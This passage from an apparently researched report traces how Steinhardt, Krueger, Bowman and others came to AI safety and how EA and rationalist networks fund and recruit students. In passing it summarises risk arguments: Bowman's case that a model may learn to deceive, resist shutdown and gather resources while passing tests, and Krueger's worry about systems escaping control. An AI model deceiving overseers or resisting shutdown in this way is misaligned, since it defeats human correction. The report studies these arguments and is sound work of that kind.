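He was nonetheless open about the longer-term worry. In June 2015 he published an essay on long-term and short-term challenges in AI safety, and in 2016 he wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei, Christiano and three others. The paper described the field's fears in roughly the terms he had recommended to Muehlhauser two years earlier. By then Steinhardt had gained an audience and collaborators through the networks, and he was helping to change how their members explained their concerns to computer scientists.

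He also worked with the networks before he graduated, consulting part-time for Open Philanthropy and teaching at SPARC, a summer programme that a later part of this report examines. After his doctorate he spent time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before joining Berkeley's statistics faculty in autumn 2019. In Imbue's *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, an interview from his early years there, he discussed what he had learned at OpenAI about scaling, the finding that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them on more data. He named that research and GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 language model, among the work that had influenced him most. By then he had been committed to AI safety for at least five years, so the evidence that alarmed Bengio in 2023 can't have brought Steinhardt to the field.

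His adviser at Stanford, Percy Liang, also received Open Philanthropy money. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* records a grant of $1,337,600 over four years for research on AI safety by Liang and about three graduate students. One of its stated purposes was to build a pipeline of younger researchers. Nothing else around Steinhardt comes closer to openly cultivating students, but the grant began too late to explain how he came to the field. It started in July 2017, nearly four years after the meeting at MIRI and about a year before he finished. The topics in Liang's proposal, such as resistance to attack and systems that detect when they are uncertain, resemble those on Steinhardt's home page. Steinhardt had already spent years on the subject, so he could have interested Liang in it as easily as the other way round. The grant page doesn't show which happened.

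Steinhardt received large grants once he had a laboratory. *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, lists a grant of $1,111,000 over three years from December 2019, mostly to fund students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* lists $2,587,634 for computing from May 2025 and mentions further support in March 2022. Open Philanthropy also recommended $100,000 for running the lab and granted $50,000 for a workshop on human-level AI that Steinhardt led at Mila. The four grants with stated amounts total about $3.85 million.

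Money on this scale gives anyone a reason not to change their mind, but it can't have created an opinion that Steinhardt already held in 2013. Besides receiving money, he helped write the terms under which other academics applied for it. *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), a call for research proposals, names him as co-author of the part on measuring and forecasting risks.

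### David Krueger

Krueger says he entered AI because he was afraid of it. Most of the evidence is his own recollection, though he has told the story several times with little change.

Krueger's path to AI safety began in 2007 at Reed College in Oregon. He recalls that a fellow student, who admired the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, convinced him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. Until then he had thought AI was pure science fiction. Kurzweil is a leading transhumanist who hopes technology will carry people beyond their biological limits, a hope many early rationalists shared. But he is best known for expecting superhuman AI to turn out well, so an undergraduate who caught his enthusiasm would have had little reason to fear AI, even while believing it was important.

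Krueger took the few relevant courses Reed offered and concluded that nobody knew how to build human-level AI. In the summer of 2009, on a neuroscience placement in Houston, he heard a five-minute talk on neural networks. The idea appealed to him at once, but the speaker ended by saying that neural networks didn't work. In late 2012, while he was giving up on a career in music and deciding which of half a dozen subjects to study, he picked Hinton's online course on neural networks more or less by chance. He learned from it that they did work, and human-level AI, which he had thought was probably a century away, now seemed more like a couple of decades away. He says that within an afternoon he knew he had to join a deep learning research group.

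Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, a column for New Scientist, writes that before 2012 he already knew the arguments that AI systems would insatiably seek power and resist being shut down. Elsewhere he has recalled that people in "obscure corners of the internet" were making such arguments and that he thought the arguments were pretty good. He doesn't name the websites. LessWrong is the most likely candidate because it was the best-known place online for that discussion, but this is an inference. Krueger describes encountering the arguments through reading and mentions no mentor, meeting or programme from this period.

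Krueger also accepted the arguments only in part. He was never quite convinced that a superintelligent AI would necessarily want to take over the world, but he thought people might well build one that did, through recklessness or negligence. This came from a view of society he had formed separately from the arguments about AI. Economists such as Keynes had expected people to be working 15 hours a week by now, and there was enough wealth to feed everyone, yet some people were overworked while others starved. Krueger blamed competition, and he feared it would also lead companies and governments to gradually replace people with AI, even if hardly anyone wanted this.

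The social argument is still central to his case. In the 2023 column he imagines a system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping and killing everyone. He suggests that many people would switch it on. This worries him more than any single reckless person would, because the risk grows with each person who takes the bet. If n people take it independently, the chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50% when n reaches 69. The risk in this calculation depends on how many people would gamble and whether anyone could stop them, not on what a superintelligent AI would naturally want.

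Krueger began a master's degree in Montreal in 2013. He says he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. He found that they mostly hadn't thought about it, although he met a few researchers who welcomed the prospect. He gave Canadian members of Parliament the same account, saying he was "already concerned" about extinction and had hoped the experts would reassure him. He spent the following years arguing with other researchers, including Bengio, one of his supervisors. He also told the parliamentarians that the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and that people feared for their careers if they raised it.

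Krueger's accounts differ somewhat. In the New Scientist column he writes that he had assumed researchers must have good reasons for their calm, which sounds as if he mostly trusted them. In Parliament he sounded more worried from the start. The two accounts are compatible, since a person can be frightened of something and still expect an expert to explain why it's harmless. But Krueger now campaigns on the subject, which gives him some reason to remember himself as worried early and alone. In the Future of Life Institute's profile, *David Krueger*, he says he got into AI out of worry about its effects on society, "and x-risk in particular". That profile dates from his years at Cambridge, which began in 2021, and he was responding to a question about why he cares about existential safety, which makes such an answer more likely.

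Krueger has published an email that he sent to his Montreal research group, apparently in early 2015, siding with what he called the alarmists. He recommends a page of interviews on the LessWrong wiki that he had only recently found. The email confirms that he was arguing that AI was a risk years before any known grant, and that he was reading LessWrong by then. It also suggests that he didn't know the site very well, since the interviews were among its more obvious resources for a machine learning student.

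Krueger gained contacts in the networks before he finished his doctorate. One was Owain Evans, who supervised him on an internship and later co-wrote part of an Open Philanthropy call for proposals to which Steinhardt also contributed. The internship must have come after Krueger entered AI, when he was already worried. He used to believe he was the first person to join the field largely out of fear of extinction, but later learned that Evans had done so a couple of years earlier.

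The grants start in 2021, when Krueger was setting up a laboratory at Cambridge. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund says its team made a $200,000 award that February through the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA grant-maker. Its reasons included that the lab had fewer than two graphics processors per member, and that a professor directing a safety lab could train a steady supply of new researchers. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 over four years for his research. A later Open Philanthropy page, for a £5,000 grant to his collaborator Usman Anwar, dates that support to April 2021. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Krueger among the recipients of a programme of awards from 2022. More recently, small donors have supported his non-profit, Evitable. Manifund's *David Krueger*, a page on a crowdfunding site for charitable projects, shows four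 donations totalling $5,282.

These funders chose Krueger because he was already working on AI safety. He had been in the field for eight years when he first received their money, and had faced some ridicule and professional risk for his views. Mila also lists him as affiliated with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Like the funding, these affiliations suggest that he already held his views and found colleagues who were receptive to them.

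Krueger's history does undermine the claim that he is an AI expert whom long study of AI convinced of the danger. He was concerned before he became an expert. He gave the experts a chance to change his mind, and by his account their arguments were poor, but he went to Montreal with a view to test and has spent his career defending it. Any count of professors worried about AI therefore includes at least one who took up the career because of that concern.

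### Sam Bowman

Bowman took a much more ordinary academic route. In *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023), he told his former adviser that he started at Stanford largely as a phonologist, someone who studies the sound systems of languages. His focus changed during a course Chris Potts taught, when Richard Socher, then a doctoral student, gave a guest lecture on neural networks that were beginning to handle the meaning of sentences. Bowman remembers thinking that this was the first scientific result he might have something to add to.

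Bowman's doctoral work, finished in 2016, concerned a task called natural language inference. Given two sentences, a program has to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The existing collections of examples were far too small to train a neural network, so Bowman paid online workers to write about 500,000 new sentence pairs. At first, neural networks scored about the same on these pairs as the best older methods. Within months other researchers had designed better networks, and in time the scores approached Bowman's estimate of human accuracy.

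He distrusted those scores because most of the sentences described everyday photographs, and a program could do well by memorising facts about dogs and frisbees. At New York University he and his colleagues built a second collection from ten kinds of text, including news articles and telephone calls. Programs could train on only five, and Bowman expected them to do worse on the others. To his surprise, they did about as well on the unfamiliar kinds as on the familiar ones, and he has said he still doesn't really know why.

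Nobody has documented any contact between Bowman and EA or the rationalists while he was a student. Ray Kurzweil's name comes up in both Bowman's and Krueger's student years, but that proves little. Google paid for Bowman's first data collection after a lead that Bowman thought had some connection with Kurzweil, and the result was half a million sentence pairs, many of them about children and dogs in parks.

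In 2021 Bowman wrote a paper on "underclaiming", or describing language models as less capable than they are. He had noticed that academics treated exaggeration as a serious offence but excused or even approved of understatement. To push back against hype from companies, many cited failures of old or small systems as if they applied to the best ones. Bowman told Potts that this was fighting bad science with bad science. He thought a false consensus that the models were weak would make it harder for researchers to deal with the models' social effects, and with the technical problems that appear only in the most capable ones. He wanted people to report what the systems could do, even when that wasn't much.

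Potts raised a good objection with Bowman. People write to researchers wanting to use models in ways that would be disastrous, such as screening job applicants with a program trained on film reviews. Telling them that the technology doesn't work may be the safest answer even when it isn't quite true. Bowman replied that he had aimed the paper at how researchers talk to one another, and that careful testing would expose a bad screening tool anyway.

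The paper is the best evidence that Bowman's alarm came at least partly from his own work. He had spent years making tests for language models and watching the models pass them, so he had good grounds for thinking his colleagues hadn't kept up with what the models could do. But the paper is about how capable the models are, and a person can think them very capable without expecting a catastrophe.

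Bowman discussed the catastrophe in the essay that launched his alignment research group, published on the NYU website in 2022. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its operators intend. In the technical half of his argument, he wrote that AI systems had reached human level on most tests the field considered credible in 2018 or 2019, and that the pace had shocked him and professional forecasters. He argued that another decade of such progress could produce human-like performance in most language use, reasoning and planning. People would then give such systems long projects, having them write plans, carry out the steps and revise the plans as results came in.

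The strategic half is the subgoals argument that Hinton used the following year. In Bowman's version, a system may resort to deception to stay switched on and gather resources, and training might not prevent this. A model rewarded for telling the truth may learn to do so, but one that understands its situation well enough could instead learn to say whatever its developers believe, and most tests would not distinguish the two behaviors. In Bowman's view, the danger strictly requires only that the system be competent enough and too opaque for people to check its reasoning reliably. He thought that level of competence was plausible if current trends continued, and that opacity was the normal result of building AI with deep learning.

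Bowman knew much of the technical half at first hand. The strategic half is essentially the argument that Krueger had read on the internet before 2012. In the essay, Bowman imagined a colleague asking whether all this is really just effective altruism (EA), and answered, "a little, but not really." He had been in touch with people around EA "pretty often lately", at first because Giving What We Can had inspired him to donate to charities that had nothing to do with AI. He wrote that the community talks more than most about the long-term course of technology, which "got some of these ideas on my radar". He added that EA has no special claim on the ideas and that people can arrive at them in several ways.

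This is the clearest statement of EA influence by any of the three, and Bowman made it at the time, so it doesn't rely on later memory. He had reason to play the influence down, because he was writing for language researchers who might dismiss the subject if they thought it came from EA. The influence may therefore have been somewhat greater than "a little", though he didn't have to mention it at all. He is probably right that others could reach the same conclusion without EA, but by his own account he met some of it through EA.

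Bowman was an established professor by then, since the "lately" in a 2022 essay can hardly refer to a time before he finished his doctorate in 2016. An older NYU page of his has the same appeal for Giving What We Can as his current one, which is consistent with his having come to EA through charity and stayed. Neither page includes the date he joined.

Funding is harder to rule out as an influence on Bowman than on Steinhardt or Krueger, because his first full statement of concern came after his first known award. The order of events does rule it out for the other two. Open Philanthropy asked for proposals in October 2021, and its original list of the resulting awards, from April 2022, includes Bowman among those working on better ways to use human feedback. The awards totalled $14,459,002, and the list doesn't break that down. He set out his concern in an essay later that year, in which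 he acknowledged the funding and encouraged others to apply. Open Philanthropy also recommended $40,000 over three years for a dataset that his group would develop for alignment research. Still, he must already have been interested in order to apply, and the 2021 paper is further evidence of that.

A mild version of Kyunghyun Cho's remark about EA money and junior faculty fits Bowman, Cho's colleague at NYU, fairly well. Bowman had the skills for alignment research, a growing sense that it mattered, and a funder willing to pay for it. Anthropic was another influence, since he wrote the essay during a sabbatical there. He told Potts that as he got closer to "the industry heart" of the language model community, he saw more clearly the risk that outsiders would not take capable technical researchers seriously and would think them uninterested in real progress. He was learning about the models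 from people who had access to the newest ones and tended to think them dangerous.

### How far each case fits the claim

A person's history counts as student-era cultivation only if they had contact with the networks as a student, the contact came before their concern about AI safety, the networks made some deliberate effort, and that effort changed the person's mind. The table compares each condition with the evidence.

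| | Steinhardt | Krueger | Bowman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact as a student | Extensive; documented at the time from 2012 | Reading and an internship, recalled later; one email from about 2015 | None documented |
| Contact before the concern | Unknown | Yes, through reading; recalled later | Yes, as a professor; documented at the time |
| Deliberate effort by the networks | Possible; senior figures sought his opinion | None documented | Giving What We Can's appeal, for other causes; later a public call for proposals |
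| Change of mind as a result | Unknown | Partial, by his account | Partial, by his account |

Steinhardt's case fits cultivation best, but it is also the one missing the most important facts. He was in the right places at the right age, and Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Karnofsky gave him friendly attention. They might have done so to cultivate him, or because he was a gifted student who arrived with his own views and they found him useful. His readiness to criticise favours the second explanation, but only moderately, because communities that prize argument, as the rationalists do, may win people over by letting them argue. Something written before the 2012 minicamp about his views on AI would do more to settle the question than evidence of later grants.

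The claim is mostly wrong for Krueger. The rationalists, or people much like them, probably influenced him by supplying some of the arguments, but they did so by publishing on the open internet, and he changed what he read to fit his own theory about competition. If anyone recruited him to AI, it was Hinton, whose lectures convinced him that the matter was urgent, though Hinton wasn't trying to recruit him at the time. Krueger's case is closer to selection than to persuasion, since he already held the belief when he joined the field and people in the networks found him later.

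The claim is wrong about Bowman because he was already a professor when he encountered EA, through charitable giving. By his own account, EA did help change his mind, so a critic could drop the word "student" and keep much of the point. But the claim would then be weaker, because by that time Bowman knew enough about language models to reject a bad argument about what they would soon be able to do.

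He was less well placed to judge the rest of it, and in this the professors resemble the pioneers. Hinton's lectures changed Krueger's estimate of when powerful AI would arrive, and failing benchmarks changed Bowman's, much as ChatGPT changed Bengio's. Krueger and Bowman both relied on arguments the networks had been making for years for the further claim that capable machines could escape human control. Their technical training gave them good reason to take those arguments seriously sooner than other people did, but much less help in deciding whether the arguments were right.

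## How do effective altruist and rationalist networks bring students into academic AI safety?

The networks recruit students openly, whatever part they played in the lives of Steinhardt, Krueger and Bowman. They pay for summer camps, reading groups, career advice, research training and doctorates, and they survey participants. There is fairly good evidence that these programmes change people's careers, but little evidence that they change people's beliefs, which is usually what critics mean when they say that the networks cultivate academics.

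### From a first book to a first job

Recruitment usually starts with a book, a website or a friend. In 2020 Open Philanthropy surveyed people who were working on, or considering working on, humanity's long-term future. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, reports that they first heard of EA or related ideas at an average age of 20, and 9% had heard of them by 16. Someone they knew played a part in about a third of these first encounters. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed describes a shared reading list that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and William MacAskill's books. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers say that Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field.

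These networks also offer students friends and status. A campus group gives a newcomer people to argue with and older members who notice them. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, recalls that students in Harvard's AI safety group kept nudging him to apply for programmes and seemed to believe in him. Computer science departments provide very little of this to undergraduates with no publications.

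Students then get research training, usually a few weeks or months with a mentor, and money to live on. Someone gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later interrupted a doctorate in machine learning to work on AI safety, and has said personal grants left him no excuse not to try. He now runs Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models.

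Few of these recruits become professors, so figures for recruits in general are only a rough guide to those who do. Transformer reports that companies and non-profits increasingly do the research, because they have more money than universities and move faster. Recruits who do get a faculty post often train new ones. MATS, the best-known training programme, lists Krueger among its mentors, for example.

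### SPARC

The Summer Program in Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) recruits students at a younger age than almost any other program in the networks. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Anna Salamon and Yan Zhang founded it in 2012, and Zhang became its director. Each summer they invited 30 to 35 mathematically gifted high school students for two weeks. Most had done well in mathematics or computing olympiads.

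The Future of Life Institute recommended a grant of $88,050 for the camp, with Steinhardt, then a graduate student, as the named researcher. According to the proposal, the next generation of AI researchers should be "thoughtful, intelligent, safety-conscious individuals", and a good way to get them is to teach very able teenagers about AI, correcting their own biases and choosing a career that does a lot of good. AI safety research was to be "a primary consideration" in that choice. Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy funded this round of grants.

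The timetable was more mixed than the proposal suggests. In 2016 and 2017 SPARC held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk. Steinhardt taught machine learning and TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Christiano taught "Irresponsible Futurism" and "Effective Do-Gooding", and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, taught optimization. But SPARC also taught a good deal of ordinary mathematics, and Zhang taught social skills and ran improvisation games because he thought clever mathematicians often argue badly with other people. Guest speakers came from Open Philanthropy and OpenAI, as well as Dropbox and Quora.

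In 2017 the staff made half of the classes optional, and students still filled them. The founders had come to think that conversations after class often did more for students than the classes did, so they scheduled time for one-to-one conversations.

Zhang told Kumar that the staff talk about EA a lot, "but we don't push the students to become EA". He thought exposing students to good ideas was a healthier way to mentor them. Kumar adds that the instructors don't push students towards AI either.

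This is hard to reconcile with the grant proposal, but the two had different audiences. People asking a funder of AI safety for money will stress AI safety, and a director talking about other people's teenage children will stress their freedom to choose. Zhang's statement is probably true, but it rules out less than it seems to. A 16-year-old who spends two weeks among brilliant older people, several of whom take the danger from AI seriously, may not need pushing. However, these teenagers were better than most at finding flaws in arguments, and the staff were teaching them to look for such flaws.

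It is hard to say what SPARC achieved. At 30 to 35 students a year, it would have taken in roughly 180 to 210 people over its first six summers. Kumar mentions a start-up that made spreadsheets for finance, a shared house for programmers in Silicon Valley, and ESPR, a European camp inspired by SPARC that focuses explicitly on AI risk. There is no count of how many alumni went into AI safety, or of how many became academics in the field.

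Neel Nanda, a well-known safety researcher at Google DeepMind, went to ESPR at 17 or 18. He credits it with giving him ambition and friends in the community. But he had already found LessWrong and EA through Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which he read at 14, and after the camp he still expected to go into finance. He also credits the EA group at Cambridge, a call with a careers adviser and a year of internships. It's hard to tell, even from his own account, when anyone changed his mind.

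Steinhardt helped set up SPARC, so it can't explain his own views. His role does show that by 2012, about when he started his doctorate, he was already helping to bring others in.

### Advice, training and money

80,000 Hours is an EA organisation that gives career advice. It ranks the world's problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are, and runs a jobs board based on that ranking. Ahmed points out that its case for AI safety once relied on the claim that hardly anyone was working on the subject, which becomes weaker as money and people arrive. The organisation now also encourages its readers to recruit others. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* recommends student groups such as Harvard's, which it says "can drastically increase the number of students who enter the field".

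Two fellowships pay for doctorates. Open Philanthropy's began in 2018 with seven students and about $1.1 million, and it chose promising machine learning researchers, not all of whom worked on safety. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship, named after the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, took its first students in 2022. It covers fees and pays students at American, British or Canadian universities $40,000 a year. It is for people who already plan to work on existential safety, so only Open Philanthropy's fellowship could have drawn in many undecided students. Both began too late to recruit Steinhardt, Krueger or Bowman.

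MATS, which a few Stanford students started as a side project, pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, and Transformer reports that MATS had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. MATS says 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded organisations.

The 80% figure is impressive, but the twentyfold rise makes it harder to interpret. A programme that turns away most applicants can pick people who are already committed and capable, and many of them would have found another way into AI safety.

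A small circle of donors with EA ties pays for most of this. The part of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that funds recruitment and training gave away more than $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. Transformer's criticism of the field's insularity is a little more credible because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Two examples fit Kyunghyun Cho's remark about money drawing academics into the field. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, about computer science professors who used grants from the FTX Future Fund to buy a term free of teaching. The fund was the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, which went bankrupt in 2022. Ahmed said the professors saw the money as just another grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. Naomi Saphra and Sarah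 Wiegreffe made a similar point in 2024 about the rush into mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what happens inside a neural network: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Professors who take on students for these reasons increase the number of academics in AI safety without increasing the number who think AI might kill everyone.

### What the surveys show

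Four surveys since 2020 asked people how they got involved. Two, Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* and *EA Survey 2022*, were open to effective altruists in general. Open Philanthropy ran the other two, which covered people in or near the kinds of work it funds.

| Survey | Who answered | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2020 | About 2,000 effective altruists | First heard of EA from a personal contact (16.3%) or 80,000 Hours (12.8%) |
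| *EA Survey 2022* | Effective altruists | Important for getting involved: 80,000 Hours (58.0%), personal contact (44.0%), EA groups (36.8%) |
| Rose, 2020 | 217 people chosen by Open Philanthropy and its advisers | Share of credit: organisations about 40%, specific people 30%, books and other writing 15%, groups and forums 10% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2023 | 329 people in or near work on global catastrophes | Among their top four influences: a university group (25%), 80,000 Hours (20%), EA conferences (12%), Yudkowsky's writing (11%) |

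The first two are about joining EA, which many people do because they care about global health or animal welfare. Open Philanthropy's surveys are more relevant, though many of their respondents worked on pandemics or on building the EA movement, and neither survey gives separate results for professors.

Respondents to the 2020 survey spread credit for their recruitment over many organisations, authors and friends, so the survey doesn't support tracing the field to a single camp or donor. Rose had thought it plausible beforehand that a handful of recruiting efforts had mattered a hundred times more than the rest. Among EA groups, however, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received about half of the credit, and universities like these supply a large share of future professors.

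The main problem is the sample. Open Philanthropy and its advisers invited 242 people whose careers they considered especially valuable, offered each of them $200, and got answers from about 90%. That is an excellent response rate, but it doesn't correct for how they chose whom to invite. Rose calls the result "primarily data about success stories". Someone who went to a few meetings of a campus group, rejected the argument and left would not have been invited, and there may be many such people. Even among the successes, respondents complained more often about rationalist organisations and writing than about other organisations and writing.

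The 2023 survey has the same weakness and a second one. Open Philanthropy's recruitment team asked about programmes it funded and found some respondents through them, so it isn't surprising that 60% listed one of those programmes among their top four influences. The results still help in judging the influence of individual programmes. Seven of the 329 respondents named ESPR and six named MATS, although most of the influences people described dated from 2020 to 2022, before MATS grew.

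Rose's survey covered what had most increased the good that respondents expected to do, and the 2023 survey covered what had shaped respondents' careers. Neither focused on belief, so someone who already feared AI at 15 and got a first job through a campus group at 20 could truthfully give the group most of the credit.

### Ahmed's study and the replies

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied these networks from outside, and with much less sympathy. Their *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024) opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and ends up building language models at a tech company. The student then realises that the same community is shaping what industry, universities and governments think about AI. The paper examines four places where the community both grows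 and produces its knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the community's growth and its production of knowledge reinforce each other, as newcomers learn what counts as a good argument from the people who are also offering them friendship and jobs.

This is a plausible account of how a group could become too sure of itself. But the paper examines how the community sustains itself, and doesn't measure how far any practice changed anyone's views. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue in which it appeared, went further, telling Hendrix that it shows a deliberate, funded effort to build a "funnel" that pulls scientists into a specific ideology. The funnel certainly exists, since its builders describe it in their own reports, but its existence doesn't show that it changes the beliefs of the people who go through it.

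Ahmed gave a more nuanced account than Metcalf, telling Overthink that most of the people interviewed were "very earnest" and that not all of them identified as effective altruists. Some wore EA T-shirts but said they just liked the community. Ahmed also said that many sceptics on the fringes became very concerned once ChatGPT came out. If so, ChatGPT persuaded people who had remained sceptical through years of contact with the community.

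Ahmed's team began its study with the recipients of FTX Future Fund grants, and a search that starts from an EA donor's list will mostly find people whom EA donors favor. The paper also describes AI safety practitioners as people interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini, in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), cite as an example of defining the field by catastrophe. That definition excludes an engineer who spends a career stopping medical software from misreading scans, and excluding such people raises the share of EA members among those who remain.

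Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, gave the most direct reply. He argued that it is wrong to dismiss people who worry about AI as insular, because they come from many countries and professions, and some would lose money if governments regulated it. The point about money is good, but the one about countries is weaker, because Frazier himself attributes the movement's international reach to EA chapters around the world. Students in Oxford, Nairobi and Manila who have all read *The Precipice* got the argument from the same source, even if they differ in most other ways.

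*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts much of the diagnosis by Ahmed's team, including the risk of an intellectual monoculture, but criticizes them for offering no remedy. It proposes a code of practice under which researchers would publish their materials so that outsiders can check them. This would help improve the arguments, whoever makes them. When someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, a commenter replied that it was hard to find the main point.

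### David Duvenaud and the appeal of the people

In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, as one of several AI researchers Gates was asking about risk. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he called himself "a hanger-on to the AI safety world" and said the main attraction was probably the people, whom he found "surprisingly awesome". He said they thought hard about what kind of lives they were making for themselves, and were so honest about their own motives that they raised his expectations of what a human life could be, which had happened to him only a couple of times before.

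He also feared runaway machines, and called his fears "pretty mainstream among AI safety people". He thought most of humanity would end up in the position of monkeys, whose fate depends on a slightly cleverer species whatever they do. He had read Christiano and Critch, two of SPARC's founders. By his own estimate, he had spent hundreds of hours thinking about human-level AI and the distant future, and another 400 or 500 attempting safety research. He was a little ashamed that he had abandoned several projects halfway.

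He didn't simply adopt the community's opinions. He thought governments could produce a permanent dictatorship without AI, and wondered why people in AI safety talked about this so little. He expected the practical alignment research of the time to fail, but thought it was about the best thing anyone could do. Near the end he began to suspect that his views were less typical than he had assumed, and admitted that he hadn't had many long conversations about them. This uncertainty suggests that the group hadn't thoroughly indoctrinated him, since people who have been indoctrinated usually know better what their group thinks.

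Duvenaud may have admired these people because they already thought as he did. Years earlier, a book by the physicist E. T. Jaynes had won him over to Bayesian reasoning, which LessWrong users also favoured. Or his admiration may have made him more ready to accept what they said about AI, since most of us listen more readily to people we admire. Knowing the order of events would help, but the published transcript replaces his answer about when he first heard of AI safety with a one-line summary that gives no date. He might not have been able to tell which explanation was right anyway, since he told Gates that our motives aren't very clear to us and guessed that his own main motive was status.

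He also predicted that AI safety would eventually become high-status and that this would be "the beginning of the end", because fields do their best work when people join for the problem rather than the prestige. The competition for places at MATS suggests that it now is high-status.

### Telling selection from persuasion

A group can come to agree because it gathers people who already hold a view or because it changes the minds of those who join. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose 200 students hear a talk about AI risk, and 20 of them were already worried. If 15 of those 20 join the campus group, along with 5 of the other 180, then three-quarters of the group is worried, compared with a tenth of the audience, even though nobody has changed their mind.

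Before-and-after figures don't solve the problem. According to the title of a 2024 post listed in LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, the share of people working on AI safety among those who took a 2022 alignment course rose from 5% to 37%. But everyone on the course had chosen to study alignment, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some of them would have moved into the field without the course. The figure also measures jobs rather than beliefs, and a person can believe for years that AI is dangerous before finding paid work on safety.

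Better data would need a comparison group, which competitive programmes could draw from their rejected applicants. MATS could track the applicants who only just missed a place and compare them with those who only just got in, since the two groups should be similar. If 80% of those admitted and 70% of the near misses end up in AI safety, the programme made a difference of about ten percentage points. If only 20% of the near misses do, it made a difference of sixty. ChatGPT's release affected both groups, so it wouldn't distort the result. Some near misses would find similar training elsewhere, which would make the programme look less effective than it is.

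To measure changes in belief, the organisers would have to ask every applicant, before the admission decision, how likely they think a catastrophe is and why, then ask again two years later. They would also need answers from the people who dropped out. If a programme persuades half of its students and repels the rest, it will look far more persuasive than it is if only the first half responds. A campus group could also randomly assign some students to study the standard reading alone and others to study it with a discussion group and a free dinner. If the second group became more worried than the first, company would explain some of the effect usually credited to the argument. A third group could read the best critics as well.

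None of this would work well for camps like SPARC. Rose's respondents thought on average that 16 would have been the best age to hear about EA, four years earlier than most of them did. If recruiters act on this, they will reach people who have no earlier opinion of AI to record, and the younger the recruits are, the harder it will be to tell afterwards how recruitment affected them.

Researchers also can't run a trial on a handful of professors who are already in post. For them, researchers have only records like Krueger's email to his research group. These records matter because a professor who joined already convinced adds less to the case than one who was persuaded by the evidence.

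## Who had put the argument to Hinton and Bengio before they accepted it?

About eight years before Bengio accepted the argument, Krueger sent his alarmist email to a research group that Bengio led, and Bengio argued with him about it. Hinton discussed the subject in 2015 with Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had done most to publicise it. So both pioneers had heard the argument before they accepted it, often from people in or near the networks.

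Contacts like these may supply a scientist with an argument, encourage one who is already worried to speak out, or provide a platform. Encouragement and platforms mostly affect how many people hear about a belief, so they are weak evidence of where it came from.

### The Montreal mailing list

Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013 and at first kept his worries to himself. He recalls that the subject came up over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen after someone built superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it would eat the earth and that what came next was hard to predict, and the others looked at him as if he were crazy.

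The real debate began after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In it, he made the subgoals argument years before Hinton did. His institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), so he was working very close to the networks. The press covered the book widely, and Krueger remembers almost every AI researcher being annoyed. Bengio went on Radio-Canada to play down the danger. He then sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, with an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter, which had called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial".

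Krueger answered that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research agenda published with the letter was too mild, probably because its authors wanted wide support. He wanted researchers to refocus radically on the risks. He wanted political change even more, because companies and countries would profit from powerful AI long before they suffered from its dangers. He also quoted a passage from the agenda on why a system might resist being shut down, and pointed out that nobody had solved this problem.

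Bengio received the argument in an email from his own student in about early 2015. The email drew 66 replies, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio.

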